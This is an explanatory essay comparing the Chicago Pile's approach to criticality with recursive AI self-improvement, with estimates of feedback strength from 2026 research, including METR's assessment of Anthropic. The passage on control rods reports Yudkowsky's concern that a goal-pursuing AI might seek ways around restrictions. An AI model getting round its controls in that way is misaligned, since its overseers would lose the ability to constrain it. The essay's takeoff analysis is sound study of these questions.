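The last column reaches zero at about layer 56. The foil reading rose about fivefold between layers 15 and 29, and nearly threefold between layers 51 and 54. Someone who looked only at the readings would have seen growth speeding up, but would have had no clear way to tell which layer would make the pile critical. Fermi could tell because he knew from theory which quantity to plot.

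### The Chicago Pile experiment

The team built the pile in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's sports stadium and stopped at layer 57. The pile contained almost 400 tons of graphite, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, and had no radiation shield or cooling system. During construction, the team kept cadmium strips in the pile as a precaution. Any one strip was enough to keep it below the critical point.

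The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) reconstructs the experiment of 2 December 1942 from interviews with participants and the chart of neutron intensity. That morning the team took out all the control rods except one, which the physicist George Weil moved by hand. At 10:37 Fermi told him to pull it out until 13 feet remained in the pile. The counters clicked faster and the pen on the chart rose. Fermi pointed to where the pen would level off, and a few minutes later it leveled off there.

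Seven minutes later, Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and at eleven o'clock another six inches. He moved it twice more before 11:30. Each time, the intensity rose and levelled off at a higher value, because *k* was closer to 1 but still below it. Fermi then had the automatic safety rod put back in as a check. Soon after the team withdrew it again, it slammed back into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

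They resumed in the afternoon, and at 2:50 Weil withdrew the rod another foot. The counters could hardly keep up. At 3:20 he moved it six inches, and the intensity levelled off once more. Five minutes later Fermi asked him to withdraw it another foot and told a colleague that this time the trace would keep climbing. Fermi calculated the rate of increase repeatedly over the next few minutes, because a steady percentage rate would mean that the reaction was sustaining itself. The rate held, and he announced that "the curve is exponential".

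### How fast the reaction grew

*k* was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out of the pile. According to *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. That would be 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase, but Fermi's report doesn't support those figures.

Fermi writes that the intensity doubled about every minute with all the cadmium out. He also gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, but this is the time the intensity takes to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.72), which means it doubled about every 83 seconds. The two-minute doubling time may come from confusing the relaxation time with the doubling time.

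Accounts of the experiment's length also differ. *The First Reactor* says the pile ran for 28 minutes and that Fermi had it shut down at 3:53. But a footnote changes the time of the rod's final withdrawal from 3:25 to 3:36, which it calls the accepted official time, and that would leave only 17 minutes. Argonne National Laboratory, which grew out of the Chicago project, describes the 28 minutes as the time the team took to achieve a self-sustaining reaction. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says the pile was critical for 4.5 minutes, and the Nuclear Museum also says less than five.

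The pile's power, which reached about half a watt, gives a rough check. By Fermi's conversion between foil readings and power, the reading at layer 54 corresponds to about 0.003 watts. The pile was probably producing at least that much just before the final withdrawal, because it was closer to the critical point by then. Going from 0.003 watts to half a watt is an increase of about 175 times, or between seven and eight doublings, so an increase of 16,000 times is very unlikely.

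If the intensity doubled every minute, seven or eight doublings would take about seven or eight minutes. The run could still have lasted 17 or 28 minutes if the intensity grew more slowly, for example because the last rod was still partly inside the pile.

### Delayed neutrons

At a *k* of 1.0006, a population of neutrons takes about 1,155 generations to double:

ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155

Each generation lasts about a twentieth of a second on average if the doubling takes one minute, or about a tenth if it takes two. Both are far longer than most neutrons take to cause another fission. In a graphite pile, a typical neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to slow down and reach another uranium nucleus.

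The difference comes from a small minority of neutrons. More than 99% are prompt neutrons, which appear almost immediately when a nucleus splits. The rest, about 0.65% for uranium-235, are delayed neutrons. They come from the radioactive fragments left by the fission, which release them only when they decay. The handbook sorts these fragments into six groups with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.6 seconds. (A half-life is the time in which half of the fragments decay.)

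The average delay is about 13 seconds. Only one neutron in about 150 is delayed, but the long wait adds about 0.08 seconds to the average generation:

0.0065 × 13 seconds ≈ 0.08 seconds

This is an average for a reactor running at constant power. When the power is rising, neutrons with short delays make up a larger share of those arriving at any moment, so the effective generation time is a little shorter. Standard reactor equations with the handbook's six groups give a doubling time of about 75 seconds at a *k* of 1.0006, which is between Fermi's two figures.

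Without delayed neutrons, 1,155 generations would take little more than a second, and the pile's intensity would double about fifty times a minute. In practice, Fermi found the pile easy to control by hand. When one of the control strips was a centimetre from its critical position, the intensity took about four hours to change by a factor of *e*. An operator could hold the power steady just by moving the rod a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure, because air in the pile absorbs neutrons.

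### Prompt criticality

Delayed neutrons slow a reactor down only if the chain reaction needs them. If a fraction β of all neutrons is delayed, the multiplication factor for the prompt neutrons alone is

prompt factor = k × (1 − β)

In the Chicago Pile this was 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so the reactor was subcritical on prompt neutrons alone. A chain of prompt fissions died out after about 170 fissions on average, and the reaction continued only because delayed neutrons started new chains. These neutrons acted like the outside source *S* in a subcritical reactor, except that their number grew with the reaction.

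A reactor is prompt critical when the prompt factor reaches 1, so that prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. For uranium-235 this happens at a *k* of about 1.0065. The table gives approximate doubling times for a reactor with uranium-235's delayed neutrons, assuming a prompt generation lasts a thousandth of a second.

| *k* | Prompt factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 0.994 | 75 seconds |
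| 1.003 | 0.996 | 5 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 1.000 | 0.6 seconds |
| 1.01 | 1.003 | 0.2 seconds |

Between the first and last rows, *k* rises by less than 1%, but the power grows several hundred times faster. If *k* were 1.01, the power would grow about thirtyfold in one second and about a thousandfold in two, unless heat or something else lowered *k*. An operator would hardly have time to notice the change, let alone move a control rod. In reactors whose prompt generations are shorter than a thousandth of a second, the power would grow even faster.

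The safety measures in Chicago depended on slow growth. Besides Weil's rod and the automatic rods, there was an emergency rod held by a rope that the physicist Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut with an axe. Three more men waited above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution. These precautions were reasonable for a reaction that took about a minute to double, but the men could not have stopped one that doubled five times a second. With all its cadmium out, the pile was less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

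Fermi later explained, in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that his team had designed the experiment to proceed slowly, unlike an atomic bomb. A bomb has to become supercritical on prompt neutrons alone, because it blows itself apart long before most of the delayed neutrons appear.

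## Where the comparison with criticality holds and where it strains

People have compared thinking machines to nuclear reactors since 1950 and drawn quite different conclusions. Parts of the comparison apply well to AI research, but others depend on facts about neutrons that have no counterpart in research, or on a generation time far shorter than any AI developer has achieved.

### How writers have used the comparison

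Eight years after Fermi's experiment, the mathematician Alan Turing responded to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Lovelace, a Victorian writer on computing, had objected that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On this view, a machine given an idea responds and then falls quiet, like a struck piano string. Turing also compared such a machine to an atomic pile too small to be critical, where a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that soon fades. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical too, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

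Turing was writing about originality. His chain reaction consists of ideas in a single mind, and he doesn't suggest in the passage that the mind redesigns itself as the reaction goes on. He didn't claim to have proved anything, and described such passages as "recitations tending to produce belief".

Yudkowsky (2008) applied the comparison to self-improvement in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he had drafted by August 2006, before his debate with Hanson. He warned that an AI's intelligence could leap upward once it passed "some threshold of criticality". Many people doubted this because AI research had been so slow. Yudkowsky replied with a surprise from physics that he called loosely analogous. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from splitting atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later Fermi's pile was running. The physicists' work took years, but the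 reaction itself ran on the much shorter timescale of neutrons. Yudkowsky thought the doubters were similarly confusing the speed of AI research with the speed of a future AI. He also pointed to the difference between one improvement triggering 0.9994 further improvements on average and one triggering 1.0006.

He used the pile again in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, where it showed that a regular process can change abruptly. In his 2013 report Yudkowsky was more careful. A footnote explains that he intends no argument by analogy and is only starting with a simple process before turning to a complicated one. He described *k* as the return on investment for neutrons, then used it to sort opinions about what would happen if an AI reinvested its gains in itself:

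- If *k* is well below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, so reinvestment soon stops helping.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already grows roughly exponentially, and AI gradually raises its growth rate. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
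- If *k* is far above 1 even for quick improvements, there is an "intelligence explosion". The AI rewrites its software or obtains more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Self-improvement might fizzle if the gain grows only with the logarithm of the work. Suppose an AI does 1,000 units of work on itself and gains the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.908. If it adds the gain to its work and tries again, it gains 6.915. Further rounds make almost no difference. Yudkowsky warned that the three scenarios are points on a spectrum that combines several independent questions into one.

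In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to answer people who find AI's recent progress reassuringly smooth. They point out that a supercritical reaction needs no special "superneutrons", just a little more of the same uranium. They call this a threshold effect, and conclude that people should respond to AI early because there may be little time after a threshold. However, they think their main claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, holds even if AI improves gradually without crossing a threshold.

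### What carries over

In research, as in a reactor, a small change in a smoothly varying quantity can lead to a very different outcome. The number of improvements that each improvement triggers could rise steadily from 0.9 to 1.1 without any single improvement being remarkable. An observer who tracks only the quality of the latest AI system may see a smooth curve throughout. Smooth progress is therefore compatible with a later burst, though this does not show that a burst is likely.

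Amplification before the threshold also carries over. Suppose people working alone would produce one unit of progress a month, and each unit leads to *k* further units through better AI. Once the effect has settled, monthly progress is

1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k)

If *k* is 0.5, AI doubles the pace of research. At 0.75 the pace is four times the human pace, and at 0.875 it is eight times. The pace doubles each time the gap between *k* and 1 halves. A loop that approached criticality slowly would therefore transform AI research long before it became self-sustaining.

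The warning depends on *k* rising slowly, because amplification takes time to build up. At a constant *k* of 0.99, with one-month generations, the pace would take about 38 years to get within 1% of its settled level. If a single new system raised *k* from 0.5 to 1.2, the intermediate stages would never appear.

A fast pace also doesn't prove that a loop is supercritical. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research using the baseline rate of research, the changing difficulty of the problems and delayed feedback from AI. The model has a threshold at a feedback strength of one. More compute, money or human effort can speed up progress without moving the loop across this threshold. A loop above it may also grow too slowly at first to be distinguished from an ordinary acceleration.

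The reactor equations show the same thing. If people add 100 improvements a month and *k* is 0.5, the monthly total settles at about 200 within a year. If people add only one a month and *k* is 1.01, the monthly total grows without limit, but it takes more than nine years to reach 200. For most of that time, the first loop looks far more impressive.

### Improvements differ from neutrons

Neutrons are interchangeable, and a reactor contains an enormous number of them. At half a watt, the Chicago pile produced about 15 billion fissions a second, so the average number of further fissions each one caused was extremely predictable. Software improvements are far fewer and, as Yudkowsky himself pointed out, all different.

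The small numbers make *k* hard to estimate even under simple assumptions. If the number of follow-ups to each improvement has a Poisson distribution with a mean near 1, the typical error in an estimate from *N* improvements is about 1/√*N*. A hundred improvements would give *k* to within about 0.1. To reduce the error to 0.0006, the margin by which the Chicago pile's *k* exceeded 1, a researcher would have to trace the follow-ups to nearly three million improvements. The number needed would be higher if a few improvements had most of the descendants, as a few items do in Steel and colleagues' model of invention.

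A threshold can still exist when improvements are unequal. The mathematics that Li and colleagues use covers ideas of random size and still gives a definite condition for an explosion. But unequal improvements make an explosion harder to recognize and time.

Progress in AI also has no natural unit. Physicists can count neutrons, but AI ability can be measured in many ways, and the choice of measure can change the apparent shape of growth. Forethought's paper on the dynamics of explosions gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, which suggests a growth exponent of 0. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Measured by those odds, the programs have improved exponentially, with an exponent of 1. Ord shows that switching between a measure and its logarithm affects whether growth looks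 exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity in a finite time.

A neutron can also cause only one fission, whereas an improvement can keep helping for years. Developers still build on the transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind modern chatbots.

The value of *k* for research depends on how long improvements last as well as how much they help. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.01 further improvements a month. If improvements stay useful forever, the total eventually grows by 1% a month, doubling about every six years. Weaker feedback would lengthen the doubling time, but progress would still not level off, so there is no subcritical range. If improvements instead become obsolete after 50 months on average, each leads to 0.5 others in its lifetime, so *k* is 0.5 and AI only doubles the rate of progress humans would achieve alone.

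### A different threshold

In a supercritical pile, the number of fissions grows by the same percentage in every generation as long as *k* stays constant. If *k* is 1.01, each generation has 1% more fissions than the last, whether the pile is producing a milliwatt or a megawatt. The exponent *p* in the growth equation is therefore exactly 1, and a higher *k* only makes the exponential steeper.

In research models, *p* can take other values, because better AI speeds up research while harder problems slow it down. The threshold in these models is *p* = 1, which separates different kinds of growth than *k* = 1 does in a pile.

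| | Below the threshold | At the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile with an outside neutron source (*k* = 1) | Levels off | Grows along a straight line | Grows exponentially |
| Research loop (*p* = 1) | Keeps growing, by a falling percentage if *p* is above 0 | Grows exponentially | Grows by a rising percentage |

Calling a research loop "subcritical" can therefore be misleading. With a *p* of 0.8, AI systems would keep improving without human help, though each doubling would take longer than the last. In a subcritical pile, by contrast, the chain reaction dies away almost completely when someone removes the neutron source.

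Yudkowsky's explosion also requires more than a high *k*, because growth speeds up in percentage terms only if *k* keeps rising or the generations keep getting shorter. An improvement in AI could make later improvements easier to find, whereas splitting one uranium nucleus doesn't make the next one easier to split. In Li and colleagues' model, when all ideas are the same size, each new idea multiplies the rate at which ideas arrive by a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.02 and the first idea takes a month on average, the expected waits are 1 month, 0.98 months, 0.96 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 51 months.

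The value of *k* can also drift down as researchers use up the easy improvements. Fermi could treat *k* as fixed whenever he left the rod alone, because the uranium in Chicago hardly changed during the experiment. In AI research, the progress that *k* is used to predict may itself change *k*.

### Fermi could calculate, and AI researchers cannot

Fermi knew how many neutrons a fission releases, how readily his materials absorb them and how the size of a pile affects leakage. Commenters on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* objected in 2008 that nobody had a comparable model of AI. One wrote that theories of economic growth contain no such numbers for human intelligence, let alone for minds that learn faster than people. Hanson replied that growth models were far less precise than nuclear physics. He added that they seemed at least as well thought out and as constrained by evidence as Yudkowsky's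 theories, and the commenter conceded this.

Another reader thought the story supported Hanson. Fermi used an established model to make a definite prediction, and Hanson was also reasoning from established theory. A critic of Fermi would have needed to find the mistake in his calculation, so the reader wanted Yudkowsky to identify Hanson's mistake instead of warning that surprises happen. The reader conceded that the parallel was poor, partly because Hanson's argument was much less exact than Fermi's.

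By 2013 Yudkowsky accepted that researchers should not expect "Fermi-style verdicts" about when an AI would take off. He hoped they could still answer the cruder question of whether self-improvement would be explosive at all. That is reasonable, because telling whether *k* is far below or far above 1 doesn't require a precise estimate. But he gave up on answering it when *k* is close to 1 and a tiny difference decides the outcome, which is the case that makes the pile such a striking example.

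Fermi's team also measured the approach to criticality, and in principle AI researchers could do the same. From the formula for amplification,

1 − k = human-only pace ÷ actual pace

If research ran at 1.25 times the pace people could manage alone, *k* would be 0.2. But nobody can observe the human-only pace once most researchers use AI. The number of researchers and the amount of compute also keep changing, which is like changing the neutron source during a reactor experiment. Ord warns that feedback loops are extremely sensitive near their thresholds, while measurements of AI ability are rough. An estimate of *k* = 1 ± 0.1 would include both a loop that levels off at ten times the human pace and one that doubles every seven generations.

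### A sharp threshold can take decades to matter

The contrast between a *k* of 0.9994 and a *k* of 1.0006 impresses people because neutron generations are so short. At 1.0006, doubling takes 1,155 generations. If a generation of AI improvement takes a month, doubling would take about 96 years.

| *k* | Doubling time with one-month generations | With one-day generations | With one-hour generations |
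|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 96 years | 3.2 years | 48 days |
| 1.01 | 5.8 years | 70 days | 2.9 days |
| 1.1 | 7.3 months | 7.3 days | 7.3 hours |
| 2.3 | 25 days | 20 hours | 50 minutes |

The last row uses Yudkowsky's value of *k* for a nuclear explosion. Even at that value, AI progress would take more than three weeks to double if each generation took a month.

For slow generations, whether *k* is above or below 1 also matters much less than how far it is from 1. Suppose people make one improvement a month and AI begins to add to their work. After ten years with a *k* of 0.9994, there would be about 116 improvements a month. With a *k* of 1.0006, there would be about 124. Both are enormous speed-ups, but they differ by only 7%. It would be hard to tell the two loops apart even with ten years of perfect data, although they would behave very differently in the long run.

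Crossing *k* = 1 is abrupt only if *k* quickly rises well above 1 or generations are short. One of the 2008 commenters described the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky in these terms. If Fermi had been slightly wrong, he would still have had time to push in the control rods in Hanson's picture, whereas in Yudkowsky's he had unknowingly built something close to a bomb.

### Training runs as delayed neutrons

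Delayed neutrons gave Fermi's team that time. Without them, the pile's intensity would have doubled in little more than a second.

AI research also has quick and slow ways to improve models. Changes to the software around a model can help within a day, while better training methods help only once the next model is trained. Human decisions and long experiments add delays. If the quick improvements can't sustain one another, the slow ones limit how fast the feedback loop runs, just as delayed neutrons limited how fast the reaction in the Chicago pile grew.

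Suppose *k* is 1.1, and every improvement arrives either after one day or after a 90-day training run. The doubling time then depends on how much of *k* comes from each route.

| Follow-ups after one day | Follow-ups after 90 days | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 655 days |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 346 days |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 99 days |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 37 days |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 14 days |
| 1.1 | 0 | 7.3 days |

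The total strength of the feedback is the same in every row, but growth is about ninety times faster in the last row than in the first. Automation could therefore greatly speed up a loop just by moving work from the slow route to the quick one. For example, if researchers learned to add new skills to a finished model in a day instead of training a successor, many improvements would no longer require a new training run. Faster experiments and fewer human approvals would have a similar effect.

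In one respect AI developers have a larger safety margin than reactor operators. Less than 1% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed, so a reactor becomes prompt critical when *k* is only slightly above 1. If 80% of the feedback in AI research went through training runs, *k* would have to reach 5 before the quicker improvements, which don't need a training run, could sustain themselves. But growth would be fast even below that threshold. A *k* of 4 with three-month generations would double the pace of progress every six weeks.

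The margin is also less dependable in AI research than in a reactor. Nuclear physics fixes the fraction of delayed neutrons and the length of their delay, so a chain reaction can't alter them. The delays in AI research are partly engineering problems. Developers have strong commercial reasons to shorten them, and AI systems can help more as they get better at research.

Control rods have no exact counterpart in AI either. Yudkowsky noted that uranium bricks will not push a rod back out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. An AI that pursues goals might look for ways around a restriction, as companies and people do. He therefore thought the growth of self-improving AI was more like a problem in economics than one in physics. The comparison is too reassuring here, because even a correct calculation of *k* could fail if the system responded to the controls.

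### Is an epidemic a better comparison?

An epidemic is another chain reaction with a threshold at one. It grows when each patient infects more than one other person on average, a figure epidemiologists call the reproduction number. But an epidemic reduces its own reproduction number, because people who have recovered are often immune and each patient meets fewer people who can still catch the disease. Ord borrowed the term "generation time" from the study of diseases, populations and nuclear reactions, where it has the same meaning.

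In the simplest model, where everyone mixes evenly and recovery gives lasting immunity, the reproduction number is its starting value multiplied by the share of people still susceptible. If each patient infects two others at the start, the number falls to 1 when half the population has caught the disease. New infections then decline, but the many remaining patients keep spreading the disease until it has reached about 80% of the population.

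| Starting reproduction number | Share infected when it falls to 1 | Share infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

In the first row, an epidemic with a reproduction number just above 1 infects about one person in 800 and dies out, which is almost the opposite of the lesson from the Chicago pile. If AI improvements draw on a limited stock of good ideas, slightly crossing the threshold would produce a small burst of improvement, and a large burst would require *k* to start well above 1.

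An epidemic also resembles AI research in how people measure it. Epidemiologists have to estimate a new disease's reproduction number from incomplete case counts, while people change their behaviour and governments intervene. They can't calculate it from the properties of the virus alone. Forecasters of AI research have roughly the same kind of evidence, which is much poorer than Fermi's.

However, a population contains a fixed number of people to infect, at least over a short period, while one invention can make others possible. A new insight might open up new problems, just as a new variant of a virus can infect people who were immune to the old one. The bursts could then follow one another for a long time. We can't use the epidemic model to tell whether ideas run out faster than new ones come within reach, which is the same question as whether *p* is above or below 1.

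The epidemic is the better guide to how a burst might end, and the reactor to how delays control its speed. Neither includes the effect that most concerns people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which each round makes the next more productive or quicker. A disease would show this effect only if, as more people caught it, it became more infectious or took less time to pass from one person to the next.

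## Measurements of the AI research loop

If AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate whenever the returns to research, *r*, were above 1. People still do much of the work in 2026, so forecasters also need to know how much extra research each improvement in AI brings. The best evidence comes from an economics paper from September 2026 and an outside investigation of Anthropic from that November. AI has probably sped up research a good deal at one laboratory, but neither source shows that the speed-up would continue without more people and chips.

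### Estimates of the returns to research

When algorithms improve at a steady percentage rate, *r* equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this rule to put *r* at about 1. They start from an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard falls by two-thirds a year, so algorithmic efficiency triples. The numbers of staff and chips at the leading laboratories have also roughly tripled each year. In logarithms, both growth rates are about ln 3, so their ratio is about 1.

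The same paper lists other estimates of algorithmic progress, and the table shows the *r* that each one implies if research effort still triples every year. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
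| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The range includes loops that would slow down and loops that would run away. Researchers are also unsure how fast research effort has grown, because company headcounts include people who do no research and little information is available about the compute behind models trained since 2024. The calculation also leaves out the compute that laboratories use to run their own AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If such use made up 5% of research spending and grew a hundredfold in a year while everything else tripled, effort would grow faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and the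 *r* of 1 would fall to 0.86.

The rule also works only while growth is steady. If AI has already begun to accelerate its own development, dividing one growth rate by the other no longer gives the right answer.

Researchers agree more widely that ideas get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies, including one by Eth and Davidson, that reach the same conclusion for software. Any acceleration therefore has to come from the extra research effort that AI supplies.

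### How strong is the feedback?

In the simplest version of the paper's model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the feedback is the product of the three links:

strength = r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic progress)

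Progress would keep accelerating above a loop strength of 1, even if the number of people and the amount of compute stopped growing. This threshold is equivalent to a growth exponent of 1, adapted to a loop in which AI does only part of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute suggests that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as many points. With an *r* of 1, the loop sustains its acceleration only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point, compounded continuously. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more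 productive.

Nobody has measured that gain directly. For a rough figure, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at the time didn't establish that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between the two models is about 9% per point, which gives a feedback strength of about 0.56, below the threshold.

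The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as the paper acknowledges, because it comes from the staff's own estimates. In addition, a faster engineer speeds up only part of a research project. Both problems would make the true feedback weaker than 0.56.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9% per point, but the last four would have added about 17% each, enough to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

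Their conclusion also depends on *r*. If *r* were 2.1, the highest value in the table, the loop would need only about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But that value fits badly with the rest of the calculation. Tenfold yearly progress in algorithms, added to the usual growth in training compute, should raise the index by about 25 points a year, but Anthropic took more than a year to gain 16 points.

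### Ways the loop could stall

Feedback that starts above the threshold may later fall below it. AI will probably help with some parts of model development more than others, and the paper describes two ways this could turn an acceleration into a temporary "growth spurt". First, the improved part may be close to its limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's possible speed, research can at most double the code's speed. Second, the parts AI helps less with increasingly limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law.

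An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop requires AI systems that are good at improving algorithms, and results in that work are often easy to check. Such systems might advance quickly in programming and mathematics while remaining poor at jobs where success is harder to measure. The paper's condition for a broad acceleration therefore has an additional term for how much better algorithms add to general ability. If each improvement adds less than the last, algorithmic progress can accelerate with little effect on the wider economy.

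More capable models can strengthen the loop by bringing in revenue, which pays for chips and data. Total feedback could therefore be above 1 even if feedback through the laboratory's own algorithms is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues leave these effects out of their calculation, mainly for simplicity and because the larger economic loops work more slowly.

### Does research run short of compute?

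AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. The paper cites an estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most of the new researchers might not have the compute to run experiments.

The effect depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A common formula for two equally important inputs is

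effort = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *L* is research labour and *E* is compute for experiments. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases and compute stays the same.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
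| 1,000 times | 1.998 times | 32 times | 266 times |

With a σ of 0.5, effort can at most double, however many AI researchers a laboratory runs. A shortage of chips would still slow the loop if σ were 2, but it wouldn't cap it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive, partly because of data quality. It is also unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If a laboratory's compute triples but each useful experiment needs three times as much, it can run no more experiments than before.

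A laboratory could test how much compute constrains its research by randomly giving some teams extra staff and others extra compute, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper method, the paper suggests that managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either one alone achieved little but doubling both achieved a lot, compute would be a serious constraint.

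Chips may matter for another reason. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. A burst of automated research would then produce excellent algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

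However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because laboratories kept making their runs larger. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the current size of runs. The historical pattern therefore doesn't show how far algorithms could improve without more compute.

### An outside investigation of Anthropic

Almost all the figures on AI's contribution to AI research come from the companies that sell the AI. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on training, compute and unreleased models. METR isn't a wholly separate source from the September paper, because Cunningham and one of his co-authors work at METR.

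Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At twice the earlier rate, Anthropic would make two years of progress in one, which is a clear acceleration but too small to count as an abrupt gain.

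The estimate depends heavily on the choice of models and methods. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog report on the findings, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods and a figure of 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

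Unreleased models account for part of the result. Anthropic's model card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could still see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) A single jump could come from an overhang or a last missing piece, whereas feedback would produce a lasting increase in the rate.

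METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it is very uncertain about this, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

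Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

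### What a doubled pace implies

A loop well below the threshold could double the pace of algorithmic progress. In the September model, as in a subcritical reactor, feedback of strength *s* multiplies that pace by 1/(1 − *s*), as long as the outside inputs keep growing as before. With a strength of 0.56, algorithms would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as without feedback.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of *s* in the other direction. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. On a log scale, compute has supplied about 58% of past progress and algorithms about 42%. If compute contributed as much as before, better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. In the table, AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration.

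| Overall pace compared with the past | Algorithmic progress compared with the past | Implied feedback strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 0.33 |
| 2 times | 3.4 times | 0.56 |
| 3 times | 5.7 times | 0.66 |

The middle row matches the earlier calculation partly by luck. Both use the same estimate of threefold yearly progress in algorithms, and this one applies figures for the whole field to a single company. If AI caused all of a doubling, the strength would be about 0.7, still below 1.

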